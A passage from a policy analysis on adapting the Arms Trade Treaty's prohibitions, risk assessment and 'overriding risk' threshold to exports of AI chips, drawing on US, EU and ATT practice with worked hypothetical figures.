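A treaty that copied Article 6(3) and replaced "arms" with "chips" would forbid very little, because an order for 5,000 accelerators from a telecoms company seldom indicates that the chips will be used in any particular crime.

The wording of Article 6(3) adds to the problem, because it covers weapons used "in the commission" of a crime, while Article 7 also covers those that would "facilitate" one. If an army trains a targeting model on imported chips and later runs it on other hardware during an unlawful attack, the chips arguably facilitated the crime, but it is hard to argue that the army used them in committing it. Drafters who kept the test would need to add "or facilitate" to cover such cases.

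The closest real case is probably in Xinjiang, in western China. Reporters found in 2020 that a computing centre in the regional capital, Urumqi, was using Intel and Nvidia processors to analyse police surveillance footage. Both companies said they had not known of any misuse. Two years later the UN human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in the region might amount to crimes against humanity. A state that received an application today to supply that centre would have substantial grounds for refusing. The test is worth keeping for such cases, but they arise only when the customer's purpose is already public.

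Adding lesser crimes to the list would instead make the prohibition too broad. A cloud company with 50,000 customers almost certainly rents to a few fraudsters and hackers. If that statistical certainty counted as knowledge, states would have to refuse nearly every large sale.

### Naming end users

A treaty could avoid predicting crimes by listing the buyers that states must refuse:

> A Party shall not authorise a transfer of covered chips to a person named in the annex, or to a company of which such persons together own at least half.

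The United States has a national version, the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive specified American goods only under a licence. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites a 2018 law that lets the government list foreign persons it considers a threat to national security and foreign policy. A list is easy to apply because an officer or a sales clerk can search it in seconds, and nobody has to prove what the buyer intends.

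The Entity List misses anyone who uses a different name, as the Cadence case shows, and it is hard to extend to subsidiaries. In September 2025 the bureau issued a rule that applied its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November, after trade talks with China, and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would not automatically cover a company in which a listed firm held 49%. The suspension also shows how the Entity List differs from Article 6. An American administration can relax its controls in a trade deal, but a treaty's absolute prohibition should not be negotiable sale by sale.

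Lists also block people by mistake. In October 2025 BIS listed Chinese units of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, over components found in drones. The Chinese business publication Caixin reported in *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025) that the company won approval to resume normal business ten days after it took action. A smaller firm might have waited much longer. BIS estimates that a request to leave or change the list takes 15 hours to prepare, not counting the wait for an answer.

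The larger obstacle is agreeing on whom to name. China would not accept a treaty that named its military universities, and the United States would not accept one that named its weapons laboratories. If the parties had to agree unanimously, the annex would contain little beyond terrorist groups that the Security Council already sanctions. States should keep their own lists outside the treaty.

### Naming end uses

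Rivals may find it easier to agree on purposes:

> A Party shall not authorise a transfer of covered chips if it has substantial grounds to believe that anyone would use them for an activity listed in the annex.

American regulations have used this approach for decades. An older text of the rules, reproduced online in Chan Robles' *Title 15*, forbids unlicensed export of any item subject to the regulations to most countries if the exporter knows it will be used, directly or indirectly, in certain nuclear activities. A newer section, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence when the exporter knows that an item is destined for a listed end use, such as a supercomputer in certain countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule on remote access also depends on the exporter's "knowledge".

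Prohibiting a named use requires less knowledge from the officer than Article 6(3) does, because the officer has to know only what the buyer is building and does not have to foresee a crime. Such a prohibition works best when the use leaves physical traces. The American definition of a supercomputer combines a minimum computing speed with a maximum volume of about 1,180 cubic metres, so an inspector could check it with a parts list and a floor plan. By Nvidia's published figures, about 1,500 H200s would reach that speed. The definition is outdated because it counts high-precision arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations but AI training mostly does not use.

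Uses that exist only in software are much harder to detect. A laboratory that designs a pathogen and one that designs a vaccine against it may buy the same chips and run similar programs. A ban on "biological weapons work" would stop a buyer who admits to it or whose history reveals it, but not one who lies well. If drafters widened the ban to "dangerous biology" to stop that buyer too, they would also block the vaccine laboratory. A ban on all military use would similarly block an army hospital that wants to read X-rays faster. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) has separate sections for military and military-intelligence end uses, and a treaty should be at least as specific.

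The annex should therefore be short. It could cover developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, selecting people for persecution on ethnic or religious grounds, and anything that a separate AI agreement bans. Governments find these purposes hard to defend in public, which improves the chances of agreement.

### Presuming knowledge from warning signs

A ban on named uses still fails if officials can avoid knowing. Drafters could answer with a presumption:

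> If an application shows two or more of the warning signs in the annex, the Party shall presume that the chips are for a listed activity, unless it has investigated and recorded a reasonable explanation for each sign.

The American guidance doesn't go this far, since someone who ignores a red flag only risks being found to have knowledge. Some of BIS's flags would suit chips, such as a distributor that won't identify the final user, or a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed company. BIS also had a flag for cloud providers that help train certain AI models, but it depended on the export classification for model weights, which the bureau has since removed.

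A treaty could add physical checks. BIS's guidance gives the example of a customer who orders 120-volt equipment for a country that uses 220 volts. The equivalent check for chips is whether the buyer has enough electrical power to run them. Two thousand H200s fill 250 standard servers, which draw up to about 2.5 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's building has a half-megawatt supply, most of the chips are going somewhere else.

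BIS already uses a true presumption elsewhere in its chip rules, where it treats certain advanced processors as controlled data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrowed the ways of showing this when the chip's designer isn't approved or authorised. An engineer can examine a chip, so this presumption will be wrong less often than one about a buyer's purpose.

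Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 applications hide a listed activity, and that the warning signs appear in 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. The signs would flag 80 dishonest applications and 495 honest ones, so about 86% of the flagged buyers would have done nothing wrong. If officials then investigated the flagged applications, and nine in ten honest buyers could explain themselves while a quarter of the dishonest ones passed with false papers, states would refuse 60 dishonest applications and about 50 honest ones. The investigation makes the presumption tolerable, and a state too poor to investigate would either block honest trade or approve applications unchecked.

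Some honest buyers would be more likely to fail than others. A new company has no trading history, and a company in a country with poor public records may have trouble proving who owns it. The treaty should guarantee such applicants an answer by a set deadline and let them reapply with better evidence.

The table applies the draft clauses to five invented applications.

| Application | Named users | Named uses | Named uses with presumption |
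|---|---|---|---|
| A company half owned by a listed firm wants chips for medical imaging | Refuse | Continue | Continue |
| A listed weapons institute buys through a month-old trading company that gives a freight agent as the destination | Continue | Continue | Refuse unless explained |
| An unlisted contractor states that it will simulate nuclear warheads | Continue | Refuse | Refuse |
| A start-up with no trading history orders through a distributor that won't name it, for drug discovery | Continue | Continue | Refuse unless explained |
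| An established cloud company is unaware that a customer is designing a nerve agent | Continue | Continue | Continue |

"Continue" means only that the application goes on to the risk assessment. The clause that combines named uses with a presumption works best against concealment, but it creates difficulties for the start-up. None of the clauses would stop the cloud company's customer, because no warning sign has reached anyone who would act on it.

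Part of the remedy is to decide whose knowledge counts. Because it would be harsh to hold a government responsible for every fact in a private company's files, the treaty could require each party to apply the presumption to companies under its own law and to make providers report unresolved warning signs to the licensing office. Once a provider had reported, the state could no longer claim ignorance. If the treaty also treated each large rental as a new transfer, the state would have to apply the test again each time a customer signed a new contract, taking into account what the provider had learned since the last one.

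## Assessing what exported chips could be used for

In a chip treaty modelled on the ATT, the Article 6 prohibitions would stop few sales, so most applications would depend on the Article 7 assessment. That assessment works only if an officer can roughly predict what a buyer will do, which is much harder for chips than for weapons.

### The harms in Article 7

Under Article 7(1), the officer considers whether the arms "would" contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether they "could" play a part in serious breaches of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. In *Export and Export Assessment*, a chapter of the Oxford commentary on the treaty, Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016) take "would" to require a high probability and "could" to require only a potential.

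The peace and security test counts an export's benefits, such as helping a country defend itself, as well as its harms. Beijer (2021), in *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty*, welcomes this as more honest. Most arms-producing governments already weighed reasons to approve a sale, but their published criteria tended to mention only reasons to refuse.

This part of the test would be too loose for chips. The treaty does not limit "peace and security" to peace between states, and Casey-Maslen and colleagues read the phrase to include the exporter's own security. Without misapplying the treaty's words, an American official could conclude that almost any large cluster in Chinese hands undermines peace and security, and a Chinese official could conclude the same about American clusters.

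The organised crime test would be too broad. Under the main UN convention, an offence counts if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years and a structured group of three or more people commits it across borders for gain. Many online fraud rings commit such offences, and a rented chatbot that writes their messages makes the fraud easier. An officer who applied the test to a large cloud company would almost always find the potential for harm.

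Article 7(4), on gender-based violence and violence against women and children, is weaker. Some delegations wanted a separate criterion for gender-based violence, but the Holy See and states from the Middle East and North Africa opposed this. Casey-Maslen and colleagues call the outcome "a slightly messy compromise", because such violence can block an export only if it also amounts to one of the violations or offences in Article 7(1).

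AI creates similar risks. People use image generators to make sexual pictures of real women and of children, and UN investigators reported in 2025 that Iran was using facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's dress. Chip licences would do little to prevent the pictures. Stability AI trained the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, and anyone can run the finished model on a home graphics card. Those 256 chips total about 1.28 million TPP, roughly a tenth of the American data-centre limit. Licences could do more to restrict a national surveillance system, which needs many chips for years.

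### What it means to facilitate a harm

Twenty states answered the questionnaire from the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, and their readings of "facilitate" vary widely. The narrowest reading covers only arms that someone could use to carry out the violation itself. Other readings cover arms that would contribute significantly to a violation, or that could enable one without being used in it. The broadest include arms that make violations easier because they are more readily available, or because the mere sight of them makes people submit.

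The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) reads "facilitate" broadly, in its dictionary sense of making something easier. On this reading, armoured vehicles that carry detainees to a prison facilitate the sexual violence that guards commit there. The clinic rejects tests borrowed from the law of complicity because they assign blame after the event, the same objection that critics raise to an actual-knowledge standard in Article 6(3).

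Casey-Maslen and colleagues also accept that a weapon may be only indirectly connected to the violation, as when soldiers use it to round up people whom they later execute by other means. But they borrow from the law on aiding another state's wrongful act to conclude that the arms must contribute significantly to the violation, though they need not be necessary for it. The parties have not settled the matter, and Beijer notes that each state decides for itself what counts.

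The choice matters more for chips. If a police force imports accelerators and runs face recognition on them to find and arrest members of a banned church, the chips facilitate the arrests on any of these readings. If the force only trains the recognition model on them and runs it on cheap processors inside street cameras, the chips still contribute significantly. But the force might instead use the new chips for payroll and traffic forecasts, which frees its older chips for face recognition. The new chips have then made the arrests easier, and that is probably enough on the clinic's reading. The same reasoning would apply to nearly every chip sold to that government.

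A chip treaty should therefore require a significant contribution, and it should cover training explicitly:

> Covered chips facilitate an act if computation on them contributes significantly to it, including by training a model that someone later runs on other hardware.

This wording would miss exported chips that free up the buyer's other chips for covered uses. Counting all the chips the buyer holds would address this better than broadening the definition.

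### How officers judge a recipient

According to the working group, states mostly combine two kinds of analysis. Officers form an overall view of the recipient country's attitude to human rights, humanitarian law, terrorism, organised crime and gender. They also examine the particular goods, the end user and the likely use, and predict future behaviour from past and present conduct.

Exporting states rely on evidence from embassies, intelligence services, UN inquiries, the press and campaign groups, as well as the applicant's own documents. Article 8 requires an importing state that has joined the treaty to provide relevant information on request, within the limits of its own laws. Even so, every state finds it hard to get comprehensive and reliable information.

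The assessment must be "objective and non-discriminatory". Casey-Maslen and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect states to ignore politics, and they accept that states may generally choose their customers. They think the duty requires each state to write detailed guidelines and apply them consistently.

This method suits an order of rifles for a paramilitary police force, because UN reports may describe how the force treats prisoners, the rifles have few uses, and the same force will probably hold them for twenty years.

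### Why the method weakens for chips

Casey-Maslen and colleagues find the phrase "could be used" a little strange even for arms, since anyone could use any weapon to break international law. Officers can address this by considering how likely abuse is, and the buyer's record usually helps them judge that. A general-purpose chip could contribute to almost every harm in Article 7 and to thousands of harmless activities, and the buyer's record is often little help in predicting which.

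A cloud company founded last year has no record for an export officer to assess. An older company may have a spotless record, but it covers only the company's own conduct, not that of next year's customers. The officer may also study the wrong country, because a data centre in Portugal can serve customers in a dozen other states. Some customers don't know what their own models will be able to do. For example, a company that trains a general model to write software may discover afterwards that the model is also good at breaking into computers.

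It is also hard to show that any one shipment matters. Suppose a developer has 9,800 H200s and applies for 200 more. A training run that takes 90 days on 10,000 chips takes just under 92 days on 9,800, so the shipment saves the developer less than two days. An officer could reasonably decide that this contribution is not significant. But fifty such shipments make up the entire cluster, and an officer who assesses each one alone could approve them all.

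The customers renting the chips also change. If 30% of a data centre's capacity passes to new customers each year, the original customers will have only about 17% of it after five years. The officer's assessment might therefore be right on the day the licence is issued and still describe very little of the chips' later use.

The ordinary method still works when one customer, such as a defence ministry or a police computing centre, will use the chips for a known purpose. It does not work for shared clouds and general AI developers, which are the largest buyers.

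### The EU's test for surveillance exports

The European Union has applied a human rights test to some dual-use goods since 2021. Before then, EU controls on unlisted goods covered only weapons of mass destruction, military uses in embargoed states and parts for illegally exported military equipment, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and disarmament. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 added unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter needs a licence if its government informs it of such a risk. If the exporter is aware of such an intended use, it must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence.

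Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an item qualifies as a cyber-surveillance item only if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its design. An exporter is "aware" only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse; knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. The exporter still has to look into the sale, and the guidelines list warning signs such as advertising that mentions covert surveillance or an end user with obvious ties to a repressive government.

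General-purpose AI chips do not meet the design test. The guidelines say that even cameras filming a public square are not cyber-surveillance items, though a whole system that combines them with AI might be. Article 5 would therefore probably not cover a company that sold general-purpose AI chips for such a system.

EU export rules may already require something close to the treaty's Article 7 assessment for AI chips. MLex's *EU’s dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies* reports that the revised list includes AI processors, and exporters need authorisation for anything on the list. Article 15 of the EU's dual-use regulation requires governments deciding on applications to consider the criteria that the EU applies to military exports, which include the recipient's respect for human rights.

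Evidence about the surveillance controls is limited. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Governments granted 293 authorisations and issued 13 denials. The denials were about 4% of those decisions, down from nearly 6% in 2023. But 233 of the applications were for telecommunications interception systems, which were on the EU's list long before Article 5, so the totals are weak evidence about the newer test. The low refusal rate may mean that most of the sales were harmless, or that exporters don't apply when they expect a refusal.

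Companies have found the test hard to apply. They asked for case studies and concrete examples of items that might need a licence, but the final guidelines included neither, according to Mondaq's *EU's New Export Due Diligence Guidelines*. The National Law Review's *EU Member States Implement Additional Measures to Regulate Export* (2024) found that five governments had gone beyond the common rule by adding their own authorisation requirements for surveillance exports, which the regulation allows when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported that the Commission opened a consultation in July 2026 on whether the whole regulation had achieved its objectives.

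The EU has shown that governments can write human rights into dual-use licensing. Drafters of a chip treaty should do the same but leave out the EU's design test, because a chip's intended use is what matters.

### A closed list of harms

One way to repair Article 7 is to replace its broad categories with a short list, and to replace "could be used" with likelihood:

> Before authorising a transfer of covered chips, a Party shall assess how likely it is that anyone will use them to:
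>
> (a) develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
>
> (b) select and attack targets without human approval, or control the launch of nuclear weapons;
>
> (c) identify or track people on a large scale without independent legal authorisation; or
>
> (d) train a model that the AI agreement bans.

This list can be longer than a list of absolute prohibitions because a match leads to an assessment, not an automatic refusal. Item (c) omits the EU's word "covert" so that it also covers surveillance people may know about, such as police cameras throughout a city.

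States would find it difficult to agree on item (b). SIPRI notes that after many years of discussion they still have no specific rules on which military uses of AI pose overriding risks. It suggests that states name the uses that should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. Item (c) could be just as hard to agree on, because democracies also run large surveillance programmes and would argue over what counts as independent authorisation.

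Casey-Maslen and colleagues warn against closed lists in human rights law. Such lists can leave out emerging concerns, such as sexual violence, which became a priority only recently. Political motives have also sometimes shaped what the lists include. A closed list of AI uses in a chip treaty would likewise miss uses that nobody has thought of yet, so the parties should review the list every few years.

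Accidents are another gap. Baker (2024) argues in *International law and advanced AI* that controls on harmful uses are simple and deal well with deliberate misuse, but do less about systems that malfunction or escape their developers' control. Item (d) would help because it depends on what the developer trains, regardless of intent.

A list gives the officer fewer things to predict but does not make the remaining predictions easier. The officer would still have to guess what chips in a shared cloud would be used for.

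### Assessing the operator instead of the use

The officer could instead examine whether the data-centre operator can notice and stop misuse. This includes whether the operator verifies who its customers are and who owns them, whether it can detect a very large training job, and whether it has ever cut a customer off. An officer can check these points on the day of the application, and the answers remain useful after the customers change.

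Arms exporters already make some of these assessments. Casey-Maslen and colleagues reproduce a list of ICRC indicators, including whether the recipient has accountable lines of authority, keeps strict control over its weapons and has ordered no more than it needs. They also describe the UN's policy of withholding support from foreign security forces if there is a real risk of grave violations and the authorities fail to take corrective measures. A chip treaty could adopt the second condition, so that having one criminal customer would count less against an operator than failing to act after discovering it.

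The EU relies heavily on a similar idea when it grants global authorisations, which let one exporter make many shipments to one or more destinations. To qualify, the exporter must have an internal compliance programme. According to the European Commission, these authorisations covered €36.5 billion of dual-use trade in 2024, or 47% of the total that governments authorised. This shows that the approach can handle large volumes, but it is weaker evidence that the approach prevents harm. The EU also examines the exporter's procedures, whereas a chip treaty would have to examine those of a foreign operator.

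An operator's safeguards offer no protection when the danger is that the operator will misuse the chips. If a security ministry owns the data centre, even excellent records of who uses it will help only the ministry. The officer would have to go back to the ministry's past conduct and the list of harms.

Operators also have limited information about what their customers are doing. They can measure how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between the chips, which may be enough to recognise a large training run. But they usually can't tell whether a biology model is for vaccines or weapons, and customers have good reasons to encrypt medical or commercial data. The assessment would therefore work best for item (d) on the list, where the size of the training run is part of the evidence, and worst for small and secret projects.

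An officer who finds weak safeguards may prefer to require better ones as a condition of the licence rather than refuse it. Either decision would burden small operators most, so the treaty's requirements should scale with the amount of computing power.

### Counting what the buyer already has

Negotiators of the ATT considered in 2010 whether an exporter should assess a transfer's contribution to a "destabilizing accumulation of arms". The phrase does not appear in Article 7. It would suit chips better than it suits most weapons, because processors can pool their work, and Baker notes that states can count, track and restrict them. A clause might read:

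> Before authorising a transfer, a Party shall add the capacity of the covered chips to the capacity that the customer and its owners already hold or rent. If the total exceeds the level in the annex, the Party shall assess what that total capacity could be used for.

The officer could then work out what the buyer would be able to do, without guessing its intentions. The table shows how long clusters of H200s would take to complete training runs of two sizes if the chips ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The smaller run matches the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

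| H200s | Total TPP | Days to 10²⁵ operations | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 16 million | 292 | 2,924 |
| 5,000 | 79 million | 58 | 585 |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 29 | 292 |
| 50,000 | 792 million | 6 | 58 |

If an agreement banned unsupervised training above 10²⁶ operations, a company with 1,000 chips would need eight years to break the rule and could hardly do so in secret, while a company with 50,000 could break it in two months. The officer handling the application for 200 more chips would then have to consider all 10,000.

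Applying the same count to whole countries is cruder. The unenforced American AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries, including India and Malta, at 790 million TPP over about three years, or roughly 50,000 H200s, regardless of size. A national total is also misleading if the data centres serve foreigners, since Malaysia doesn't control a model just because it was trained in Johor. The treaty should count the chips that each customer controls or rents, wherever they are.

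That count needs a shared register, because a buyer could otherwise go to several exporting states and show each only part of its holdings. The register would miss smuggled chips and chips a country makes for itself. Exporters would object to revealing their customers to rival governments. A large total does not prove bad intent, since a search engine may need more chips than a weapons laboratory. It should therefore trigger a closer assessment but not be a ground for refusal in itself.

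### A shorter route for small and low-risk sales

A licensing office that assessed every operator and every total in full would soon have a backlog. Many ATT parties have no formal deadline for decisions. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation reports that decisions commonly take sixty to ninety days and that sensitive cases can take six months or more. States already use simplified procedures for transfers they consider unproblematic, often because they trust the other government.

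The EU does this on a much larger scale through general authorisations, which let exporters ship specified goods to specified places without applying for each sale, as long as they meet set conditions. In 2024, EU and national general authorisations accounted for about 85% of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications in the Commission's figures. Governments issued 18,549 individual licences.

A chip treaty could let a buyer receive up to 1.2 million TPP a year, a tenth of the American data-centre limit, after a simple notification. That would currently allow 75 H200s or eight of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The allowance would have to cover everything that the buyer and its owners receive from all exporters over twelve months. Otherwise a company that wanted 800 H200s could split the purchase into eleven orders, each within the allowance. The exporter would still check for prohibited users and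 warning signs.

Exports within this allowance could still be used to cause harm. The cluster that trained Stable Diffusion was only slightly above it, and some dangerous work in biology may need even less. But a full assessment would probably not detect such work either, and the allowance would give officers more time for large applications.

Larger sales could also qualify if an independent auditor had approved the operator and the operator's total holdings stayed below the level in the annex. That would be fairer than the EU general authorisation EU001, which accounts for 99% of the use of such authorisations. EU001 covers exports only to ten named countries, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, so sales to an equally careful operator in Chile don't qualify.

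### Nationality and the duty not to discriminate

The headquarters test in the November 2026 American rule goes further than a list of favoured destinations. Two companies could rent the same chips in the same building for the same work, and the operator might need a licence to serve one but not the other.

The non-discrimination duty, as Casey-Maslen and colleagues read it, doesn't automatically rule this out. States may choose their customers if they apply consistent guidelines, and a headquarters test is at least easy to apply consistently. The test also has some connection with risk. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a private company there may be unable to keep a model from its government.

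But consistency isn't enough, because a state could consistently refuse every company from a country it dislikes. The duty applies to the assessment, which has to address the harms in Article 7. An officer who refuses a maker of medical scanners only because its head office is in Shenzhen has not assessed the potential for any of those harms. The American rule doesn't go that far, since BIS reviews applications case by case. Whether that review is a real assessment depends on whether harmless applicants get licences, and BIS has made too few decisions to tell since the rule took effect on 19 November.

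ATT parties already treat countries differently. The working group's guide records that some refuse all exports to countries in armed conflict, with exceptions such as self-defence. That criterion is easier to defend than nationality because it describes a situation that any country could enter or leave. A chip treaty could apply the same principle to control from abroad:

> A Party may examine a customer more closely because of the state that controls it, but shall not refuse a transfer on that ground alone. The Party shall publish its criteria for selecting such states and apply them to every state.

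One criterion could be whether a government can compel companies to hand over models or data without an independent court's approval. China would probably meet it, and so might some American allies, whose companies would then face the same closer examination. The United States might dislike that result, but China is unlikely to accept a criterion that applies only to itself.

The clause should cover companies, not individuals. A Chinese researcher at a Canadian university uses the university's account under its rules, and the researcher's nationality is poor evidence of how the chips will be used.

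## When a risk is high enough to refuse

After assessing the possible harms and considering ways to reduce them, the officer must decide whether to refuse the export. Under Article 7(3) of the ATT, that decision depends on whether the exporting state "determines that there is an overriding risk", a term the treaty does not define. In ordinary English, "overriding" can mean very serious in itself or outweighing something else, and governments are split roughly between these two readings.

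The word "determines" leaves the judgement to the exporting state. Casey-Maslen and colleagues add that states must apply treaties in good faith, so the decision has to be reasonable. This limit is weak as long as the parties disagree about the test.

### How the word entered the treaty

Early drafts used more familiar terms. In 2010 delegations proposed a threshold of "substantial" or "clear" risk, and under a July 2011 draft, states were to refuse any transfer that carried a substantial risk of the listed harms. A year later the president of the negotiating conference circulated a text in which "overriding" described a presumption. If a state found a substantial risk that someone would use the arms for serious violations of international law, there would be an "overriding presumption against authorization". For a second group of consequences, including organised crime and corrupt dealing,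 there would be only a "strong presumption".

Within a month, the draft had dropped the presumptions and described the risk as "overriding" instead of "substantial". Several states were still trying to restore "substantial" at the final conference in March 2013. According to Casey-Maslen and colleagues, at least one influential state valued the new wording because it left room to arm governments under pressure, and sometimes armed groups, despite a risk of misuse.

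### What governments take it to mean

New Zealand declared when it ratified the treaty that it would refuse any export with a "substantial risk" of a listed harm. EU members mostly told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation that they look for a "clear risk". Other states have used "high risk" or "reasonable suspicion", often without defining them. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross considers "clear" and "substantial" consistent with the treaty's aim of reducing human suffering.

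Switzerland and Liechtenstein set a higher threshold for refusal. They declared that they must refuse an export if a listed harm would still be more likely than not after any mitigating measures have had their expected effect.

Some governments look mainly at mitigation and call a risk overriding if they can't reduce it sufficiently or at all. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic similarly asks whether mitigation can substantially reduce the risk. But this approach needs a threshold for what counts as sufficient. Without one, a remote risk that nobody can reduce would block an export, while an export with a grave risk that mitigation cuts in half might be allowed.

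On the remaining reading, the state weighs the risk against the export's contribution to peace and security. Amnesty International describes Article 7 this way, and would have the exporting state first demonstrate a positive contribution and then show that the possible harms are not so grave and likely as to override it. Casey-Maslen and colleagues point out that if Article 7 involved no balancing, its mention of a contribution to peace and security would be unnecessary. They give the example of arming people who are defending themselves against genocide. The British government reasoned similarly in 2024, when it kept supplying F-35 fighter parts that could reach Israel.

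Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote the commentary, has warned that such reasoning comes close to letting the end justify the means. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic goes further. It takes peace and security to include human welfare, so it finds it contradictory to say that an export carries a clear risk of serious violations and also contributes to peace and security. This argument is convincing if the buyer is an army that terrorises its own population, but less so if a country is resisting an invasion and a few of its units abuse prisoners, since the same shipment could help protect a city and also arm those units.

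The treaty's text probably favours balancing, but a fixed threshold fits its stated purpose better. The treaty sets a minimum, so New Zealand can be stricter without breaching it. The dispute matters mainly for states that want to approve an export despite a substantial risk. Casey-Maslen and colleagues think that a fixed threshold could become the authoritative interpretation if enough states maintain it, but that hasn't happened yet. At the March 2026 meeting of the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation, delegations stressed that there was no standardised approach to risk assessment.

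### The EU's "clear risk" test

The EU has the most developed fixed threshold, and it revised its criteria in April 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) requires member states to refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the recipient "might" use military equipment to commit or facilitate internal repression, serious gender-based violence or other serious human rights violations. The same threshold applies to serious violations of humanitarian law.

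The Council of the European Union's *User's Guide to Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2025), which advises licensing officials, explains that a "clear risk" that the buyer "might" misuse equipment requires less evidence than a clear risk that it "will". One way to reconcile "clear" and "might", which seem to conflict, is to read "clear" as describing the evidence and "might" as describing the event. If good records show that one in ten of a police force's units has fired on demonstrators, a licensing official has strong evidence of a fairly modest chance that any particular shipment will go to such a unit.

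The guide tells officers to consider foreseeable events, such as a coming election, as well as the buyer's record. An isolated violation may not justify a refusal, but a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause serious concern. A long time without a publicised incident doesn't show that the risk has gone. Governments may still apply their own interpretations, so two member states could reach different decisions on the same file.

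The Council of the European Union sets different thresholds for different risks. States must refuse to export equipment that "would provoke or prolong" an armed conflict, which is a more demanding test than "might". For diversion and damage to the recipient's economy, they only have to take the risk into account. They must also consider their own security interests and those of their allies, but "without prejudice" to the criteria on human rights, humanitarian law and regional peace. A government therefore can't use an ally's needs to excuse a clear risk of repression, though it arguably could under the ATT.

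These criteria already cover some AI chips, because they apply to listed dual-use goods when there are serious grounds for believing that the end user will be the armed forces, internal security forces or a similar body. The EU therefore applies its firmest threshold, the clear-risk test, to the buyers whose conduct is easiest to predict. An interior ministry ordering accelerators for its police would face this test, and the guide mentions surveillance equipment as a common aid to repression. A commercial cloud company would not face it directly, but officials must still consider the criteria under the EU's dual-use rules.

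### The readings as formulas

Let *p* be the probability that the exported chips contribute to a serious harm during their working lives, and *m* the share of that probability that mitigation removes, so the remaining risk is *p*(1−*m*). Let *L* be the size of the harm, *B* the export's benefit in the same units, and *t* the probability at which the state must refuse.

A state that tests for a substantial or clear risk refuses an export if *p*(1−*m*) ≥ *t*. Switzerland and Liechtenstein use the same formula with *t* just above 50%. A state that asks only whether it can mitigate the risk refuses if *m* is too low, whatever *p* is. A state that balances harm against benefit refuses if *p*(1−*m*)*L* > *B*.

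Suppose a company that develops AI models and also rents out computing applies for 50,000 H200s. All the figures that follow are assumptions. The officer identifies two dangers:

- A government customer might use the chips to find and detain members of a minority. The officer puts this at 30% and expects mitigation to remove 60% of the risk, which leaves 12%. The officer treats the harm as equivalent to 400 deaths.
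- Someone might use a model trained on the chips to start an epidemic that kills a million people. The officer puts this at 0.5% and expects mitigation to remove 40% of the risk, which leaves 0.3%.

The officer also estimates that the chips would save 2,000 lives through better medicine. For the table, a risk counts as substantial or clear if it is at least 10%, and mitigation counts as adequate if it removes at least half of a risk.

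| Reading of "overriding risk" | Refuse if | Persecution | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial or clear | 10% or more remains | Refuse (12%) | Approve (0.3%) |
| More likely than not | More than 50% remains | Approve (12%) | Approve (0.3%) |
| Cannot be mitigated | Mitigation removes less than half | Approve (60% removed) | Refuse (40% removed) |
| Outweighs the benefit | Expected harm exceeds 2,000 deaths | Approve (48) | Refuse (3,000) |

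The mitigation test and the balancing test give the same answers here by coincidence. If better safeguards removed half the epidemic risk, the export would pass the mitigation test, even though the expected toll would still be 2,500 deaths.

The "more likely than not" test fares worst. It doesn't account for the size of the harm, so it would allow the sale even if the remaining chance of the epidemic were 49%. It also doesn't account for repeated approvals. If a state approved 231 such exports, each with an independent 0.3% risk, at least one epidemic would be more likely than not. Switzerland and Liechtenstein chose this standard for weapons, where an officer can sometimes say that a particular brigade will probably shell a particular town, but nobody would call the worst outcomes from chips probable.

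Under a 10% threshold, a state would refuse the export that risks persecution but allow the one that risks an epidemic, because the threshold accounts for how likely a harm is but not how severe. A 0.1% threshold would stop both, but it would also stop exports whose only danger was a one in 500 chance of a much smaller harm.

### The trouble with weighing benefits

The balancing test takes the size of the harm into account, but its result depends on guesses. If the epidemic killed 500,000 people instead of a million, the expected toll would fall to 1,500 and the officer would approve the export. Doubling the estimated benefit would also lead to approval. If the officer's estimates of the probability, the death toll and the benefit could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true ratio of harm to benefit could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 40. An officer could therefore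 defend either decision honestly, or, under pressure from a minister, decide first and then choose figures to justify the decision.

Another difficulty is that the treaty refers to a contribution to peace and security, not to benefits in general. The 2,000 lives count only under a broad interpretation, such as that of the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which includes social and economic welfare. Under a narrower one, a cluster for designing drugs contributes almost nothing to peace and security, so *B* is close to zero and any risk outweighs it. Casey-Maslen and colleagues also observe that a small shipment is harder to justify as a contribution because it makes little difference. A hospital that wanted 200 chips could therefore do worse under the test than an army that wanted 20,000 and said they were for defence.

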